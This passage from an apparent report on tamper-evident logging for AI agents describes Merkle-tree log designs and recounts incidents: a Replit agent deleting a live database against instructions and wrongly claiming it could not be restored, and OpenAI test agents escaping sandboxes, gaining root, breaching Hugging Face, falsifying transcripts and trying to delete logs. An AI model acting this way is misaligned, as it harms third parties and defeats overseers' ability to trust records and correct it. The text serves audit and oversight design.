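      AB = H(A, B)        CD = H(C, D)
       /       \            /       \
      A         B          C         D
```

Suppose an auditor has a trusted copy of the root and wants to check the third entry. The auditor calculates C from the entry, and the log's keeper supplies D and AB. The auditor combines C and D to get CD, then combines AB and CD to get a root. If this root matches the trusted copy, the entry was in the log in exactly that form.

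The proof needed two hashes for four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compared a hash chain with its own tree structure for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log could require 800 MB with the hash chain but took about 3 KB with the tree.

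With their tree, a log's keeper can also prove that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. Without such a proof, a dishonest keeper could show one history to a regulator and another to a customer, each with a valid root. The regulator and customer would have to compare roots to discover this, and Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected unless someone audits the log. The keeper can also delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others are missing, which would suit a log with a fixed retention period.

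### PunkGo

Zhang designed PunkGo for people who run agents on their own computers, where there is no service provider to keep a log. The "right to history" in the paper's title is the principle that they are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what an agent does on their hardware. Although Zhang calls PunkGo a kernel, it runs as an ordinary program on top of the operating system.

The agent reports four types of action to PunkGo: observing, creating, changing and executing. PunkGo checks whether the agent may act on that target and whether it has enough "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do. It then adds an entry with the agent's identity, the action, the target, the details and the time. Finally, it updates a Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

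An operator can require human approval for some actions. PunkGo records the request and the person's answer. If the person refuses, the agent still loses 20% of the energy set aside for the action, which gives it a reason not to flood people with requests.

Zhang treats the agent as untrusted but assumes that PunkGo, the hardware and SHA-256 work correctly. The design doesn't cover an attacker with root access, who could stop PunkGo, edit its database and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed tree roots for someone to keep elsewhere, but it doesn't yet publish them itself.

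Zhang argues that PunkGo provides five guarantees under those assumptions. Nobody can change or remove an entry undetected, every accepted action has an entry, and the root always matches the log. PunkGo also rejects actions outside an agent's limits, and no agent can exceed its budget. Zhang outlines the arguments for these guarantees but does not give computer-checked proofs.

Zhang tested each guarantee on a small scale. In one test, Zhang recorded five actions and then edited the third directly in the database, which caused that action's proof to fail. In another, PunkGo recorded 15 permitted actions and rejected five forbidden ones. A separate program confirmed the proofs for a log of ten entries. The tests show that PunkGo works as designed, but they are too small to show how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

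On a fast desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record an observation and about 1.3 milliseconds to record other types of action. It could record roughly 400 actions a second, which is ample for one person's agents. Generating a proof from a log of 10,000 entries took about 19 milliseconds, and the proof contained 14 hashes (448 bytes).

PunkGo slows down as its log grows, because it loads all the stored hashes whenever it adds an entry. Zhang tried to test a log of 100,000 entries but gave up because filling it took too long. An agent that performs a thousand actions a day would reach that size in 100 days. The EU requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which for this agent would mean about 180,000 entries. PunkGo needs the more efficient loading that Zhang proposes before it could comfortably handle a log of that size.

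**Unrecorded actions.** The agent changes a file or runs a command itself, then submits the details to PunkGo. If it changes a forbidden file and reports the change, PunkGo rejects the report and records nothing, although the file has already changed. A separate sandbox has to block the change.

Zhang accepts as a trade-off that the log omits rejected actions, and argues that using up energy will discourage agents from testing their limits. This seems doubtful, because PunkGo rejects a forbidden target before reserving any energy. Zhang mentions recording rejected attempts as an optional extension. Operators have good reason to want it, since repeated attempts to reach a forbidden file are among the most useful warnings a log can contain.

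### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that intercepts each tool call instead of waiting for the agent to report it. They designed it for investigations of long tasks, where harm often comes from a sequence of actions. Each entry has eight fields. If an agent restarted a shop's payment service, they might contain the following:

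| Field | Contents for the restart |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rule that allowed the restart, and its version |
| Human approval | Who approved it and when, if anyone did |
| Execution | The exact command that ran |
| Effects | The result or error |
| Context | Hashes of the documents the agent had used, and whether this was a test or live server |
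| Code | Hashes of the agent software and its tools |
| Delegation | Any other agent that requested the restart |

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, which contained 100 entries in the main tests. It combines each tree's root with the value from the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It then writes the result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that no single organisation can rewrite it. Only the hashes go on the blockchain. The recorder can encrypt the contents with a separate key for each entry, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive keys to just those three.

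To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions. They edited an entry, deleted one, swapped the order of entries, or created a fork, which is an alternative history from some point onwards. The table shows how often each version of the system detected the tampering. Two versions without a hash chain detected nothing.

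| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Merkle trees solved this by keeping a hash of every entry when a batch closed. None of the versions raised a false alarm.

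The fork results are the most relevant to an agent with root. An intruder who rebuilds a log produces a second history in which all the hashes match, and only anchoring exposed this in the tests. The 100% figures in the middle column apply to an intruder who changes entries but leaves the saved hashes alone. Even with anchoring, a verifier may need a copy from another machine to notice that an intruder has cut off the end of the log.

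The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign the anchor. Both delays are short compared with most tool calls.

Each event took 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. The same storage space would therefore hold records for a little over half as long, so anyone adding the recorder to an existing machine should recalculate its retention period.

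Most of the measurements used artificial events. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from five real coding tasks, and the complete system took about 14 microseconds longer per event than plain logging.

In a simulated prompt injection, the researchers looked for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the recorder's policy field returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose the searches, and an ordinary log with well-designed fields might have done as well, so the result supports clear fields more than hash chains.

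### How often to anchor, and where

An intruder can rewrite whatever the recorder has logged since the last anchor. Anchoring in smaller batches leaves fewer events exposed but requires more transactions. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation that 100 anchors needed on a test network, then estimated the price of anchoring 100,000 events. They assumed one event a second and compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a cheaper network built on top of it.

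| Events per batch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The prices depend on constantly changing fees and exchange rates, but the networks differ enough that most users can choose on price alone. If the network is unavailable, the agent keeps working and the unanchored period grows. A dishonest operator could also delay anchoring on purpose, so someone independent of the operator has to watch for late anchors.

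Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company that only wants to audit its own agents. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the hashes. They didn't test the blockchain against alternatives such as a timestamping service.

In either case, the anchor is only a hash, so if the operator loses every copy of the entries, the blockchain will show that a log existed but not what was in it.

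### What a verified log can leave out

Hash chains, signatures and anchors provide evidence of a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries. People can easily mistake this for evidence of completeness, meaning that the log includes everything it should.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment from another preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the harness's log of itself detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. A hash chain can't expose an action that the harness left out before calculating the hashes, because the entries in the log still match their hashes.

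A log that the harness keeps about itself can therefore help prove that an agent broke a rule. One authentic entry for a forbidden action is enough if there is also a complete record of what the agent was allowed to do. The log can't prove that the agent never broke a rule, because that requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

Agent Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim to guarantee a complete record. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an event missing from a batch leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the program that handles tool calls in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make it harder to switch off recording secretly. The operator would also need a sandbox that prevents the agent from acting except through this program.

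A log can also lose entries through an ordinary fault. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw that chains its audit entries but keeps enforcing its rules if part of the audit system fails. The agent stays available, but the log may have a gap. An operator who needs a complete record should pause the agent until logging works again.

PunkGo checks the format of an agent's report but not whether it is true. An agent could falsely report that it ran a test suite successfully and supply a made-up hash of the results. PunkGo would accept the report, and its Merkle tree would protect the false entry from alteration. The log would be reliable evidence that the agent made the claim, which can still matter in a dispute.

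Agent Flight Recorder is less exposed to this problem because it records the command sent to the tool and the result returned. An intruder who controls the machine can still falsify both.

Neither system can establish why an agent acted. Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning because, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues, its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. A harness transcript may contain this reasoning, but an agent may be able to rewrite the transcript, and a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its action.

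The context field offers indirect evidence. If the agent read a web page containing a malicious instruction and then ran the command it described, an investigator has good grounds to suspect prompt injection, although the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

### Linking agents' reports to system calls

A task-level record might show that an agent cleared a build directory, while the kernel's audit log might list the same task as hundreds of deletions with nothing to connect them. The task-level record shows why the agent deleted the files, but it may be incomplete or false.

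Putting the two together helps with both problems. Suppose an agent's task was to clear old files from `/builds` and run the tests. An investigator could compare the records like this:

| Agent's record | Kernel's record | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted 214 files in `/builds` | 214 deletions in `/builds` | The records agree |
| No other deletions | One deletion in `/var/log/shop` | The agent left out an action |
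| Ran the tests successfully | No test program started | The agent's report is false |
| Changed a setting on another server | A network connection to that server | The other server's log is needed |

To make this comparison practical, the harness could give each tool call an identifier, and a program outside the agent's control could record which process the call started and when. An investigator could then follow that process and its children through the kernel's log. This works only for actions that the audit rules cover.

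Zhang proposes using eBPF to compare agents' reports with system calls, but leaves this for future work and regards the matching as a research problem in its own right. Some actions would still be hard to match. When an agent asks a background service to do something, the system calls come from the service's process. A single command to compile a program can also produce thousands of calls, most of them irrelevant.

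The comparison can be useful even if an investigator checks only deletions, changes to policy files and new network connections, which include many of the actions that matter most. The kernel's records must also go to a machine that the agent can't control, because an agent with root could otherwise alter both logs until they matched.

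## Permissions and records in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Since mid-2025, several organisations have had to work out what an agent did in an accident or a break-in. The agents' permissions determined how much damage they could do. Investigators could establish more when there were records the agents could not alter or delete.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets customers write and run programs in a browser. The agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his approval. By his account, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

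The agent didn't need root or any other new permission, because it could already access the live database and delete data from it. Lemkin's ban on changes was only text in a conversation, so nothing checked the deletion against it. Of the three limits, this case concerns policy, because no machine-enforced policy applied to the agent.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried Replit's restore function anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering it.

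Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The separation is the more important change because it removes the agent's access to live data during ordinary work, so the agent can't delete that data however it interprets its instructions.

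### An OpenAI test with reduced safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had not intended this, and no person was directing the agents.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

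According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own container with tools such as a shell and Python. The agents had no direct internet connection and installed software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internally hosted package service. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The rule that they use only one specified flaw was an instruction in a prompt.

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, without the system prompts that OpenAI's customers get, and without Auto-review. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also states that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

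Many of the agents also had tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

These conditions make the incident weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would attack something. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. The incident is better evidence of how secure the sandbox was, because a sandbox is supposed to contain a model no matter what the model tries.

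### From a shared service to root

The agents first broke their isolation without gaining any new permission. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, using a credential that OpenAI had given to all of them. OpenAI withdrew the credential from new runs in early July. Within days, agents in the ExploitGym test had set up another message board using only the access they needed to install packages.

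METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

The message board let the agents bypass the policy through an unchecked path. OpenAI had put the agents in separate containers, but the containers shared a service that could store text. Artifactory was also a confused deputy. It could fetch files from the internet, which the agents couldn't do directly, and flaws in it let the agents choose what it fetched.

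The agents also escalated their privileges several times:

| Date (2026) | System | Access gained |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI's Artifactory service | Administrator |
| 9 July | The virtual machine around a test sandbox | Root |
| 11 July | A Hugging Face production server | Root |
| 19 July | A server in OpenAI's research infrastructure | Root |

Root access to the virtual machine did not by itself give agents access to the internet. On 9 July, an agent with root tried to connect, and OpenAI's separate network controls blocked it. The agent got out only by using Artifactory, a service that could get round those controls.

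The escalation on 19 July began in a container and used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Virtual machines are meant to reduce this kind of risk, and OpenAI now requires them for high-risk and untrusted model code.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had changed any public models or datasets.

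In a smaller case, from training, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser was running with root privileges. It used them to rewrite the policy settings that determine who may use `sudo`, gave itself root and changed the time. The training system then rewarded it for completing the task, which can make such behaviour more likely. The agent could not have gained root this way if the browser had been running under an ordinary account.

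### Matching the logs of two companies

Hugging Face found the intrusion by using AI to sort its security alerts and look for connections between them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

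Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's description of its evidence. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken from 9 to 13 July, using logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox, and matched these with logs from Hugging Face's servers.

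Investigators used the sandbox's logs to identify the commands the agents had run, and Hugging Face's logs as independent evidence of what had reached its systems. The agents had encrypted much of the material, but GLM-5.2 helped decode most of it. The total includes only the actions investigators could recover. If the agents had wiped the outside sandbox, Hugging Face would have had to rely much more on its own logs.

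Hugging Face could not initially tell from any of this who was responsible, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing which model had carried it out.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same third-party account. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing their evidence.

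METR had different records, consisting of a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. To check whether any agents were missing from the transcripts, it randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

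Most of those transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a container had reset. They also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate when each one happened. Many transcripts were far too long for people to read in six days, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught several of their errors late, expects that others remain, and could not rule out deliberate deception.

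### Falsified transcripts

Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection. In one, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was a small, obvious test of the technique. More careful falsification would have been harder to find, so the true share may be higher.

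The agents' written reasoning suggests that they falsified their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them and fail the agents for obtaining an answer in a forbidden way. The scorer did not check for this. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a falsified transcript would also mislead an investigator who trusted it.

OpenAI's report acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, and believed that a scorer would have used transcripts like these. The two reports may describe different records. If they describe the same ones, METR's finding deserves more weight, because METR counted the affected transcripts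 and gave an example.

The falsification also shows that preventing agents from falsifying audit logs depends on limiting their privileges. To use the most advanced version of the technique, an agent first had to break out of its container and replace part of the system that ran its commands. The transcript still recorded this setup, but it was not reliable evidence of what ran afterward.

### Deletion and log retention

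Some agents also tried to delete records. In their reasoning, they often recognised that the log files inside their containers were not the main record, but a few still tried to remove evidence from those files in case it helped. Others tried to edit or delete messages on the board. METR saw no successful deletions from the board and thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed its copy of the board.

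METR couldn't rule out the possibility because OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, and by 19 July other agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. A copy stored separately before they gained access would have allowed METR to check.

No public report on these incidents documents an agent shortening a log's retention period. In the closest case, a group of agents tried to make their containers reset, which would have erased recent activity from their transcripts. METR found no evidence that they succeeded by 13 July, although a successful reset could have removed some of the evidence.

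The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that agents do not change retention settings. The ExploitGym agents were worried about a scorer, and making old records expire sooner would not have removed the records of what they had just done. An agent that has to free space on a full disk has a much more obvious reason to change the setting. Such a change can also look like routine maintenance, so an organisation may never report it as an incident.

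On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to turn anything off.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters article by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, cites an unnamed person's unconfirmed claim that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish a link to the July attack. OpenAI said that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

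### Time to detection and notice

Lemkin discovered his loss while he was still working with the agent. The Hugging Face case took longer, and the delay depends on which event and which company one measures from:

| Event (2026) | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory, 26 June | OpenAI discovers the compromise, 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July | OpenAI receives the alert that leads it to stop the test, 19 July | 11 days |
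| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access, 13 July | 2 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, 16 July | 5 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, 20 July | 9 days |

OpenAI (2026) published its own notice on 21 July, a day after finding that its agents were involved in the attack. Hugging Face had stopped the attack a week before OpenAI found this out.

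The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during its own cyber testing and contained it within an hour. This incident also involved agents doing things nobody had authorised, so it is mainly relevant to security policy. It suggests that a testing team can stop its agents quickly once it knows there is a problem, though containing an incident quickly is different from detecting it quickly.

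At the other extreme, the delay in the case of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. The case is mainly relevant to audit retention, because a log that keeps records for only thirty days would no longer have covered June by then.

An even longer delay became public in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign of a breach at that time. OpenAI had disclosed part of the May activity in its August report, but the researchers said the probing appeared to go further.

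About four months had passed, and PCI DSS requires logs to be immediately available for only three. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Known delays may be shorter than typical ones, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still undiscovered.

OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings, so better records would not have solved all of the company's problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted that it missed some warnings and failed to act on others. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on duty traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory. They took it offline,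 preserved its storage and fixed the flaw, and cyber tests resumed two days later.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The alert worked on 27 June, so this rule addresses that day's failure more directly than a faster alert would.
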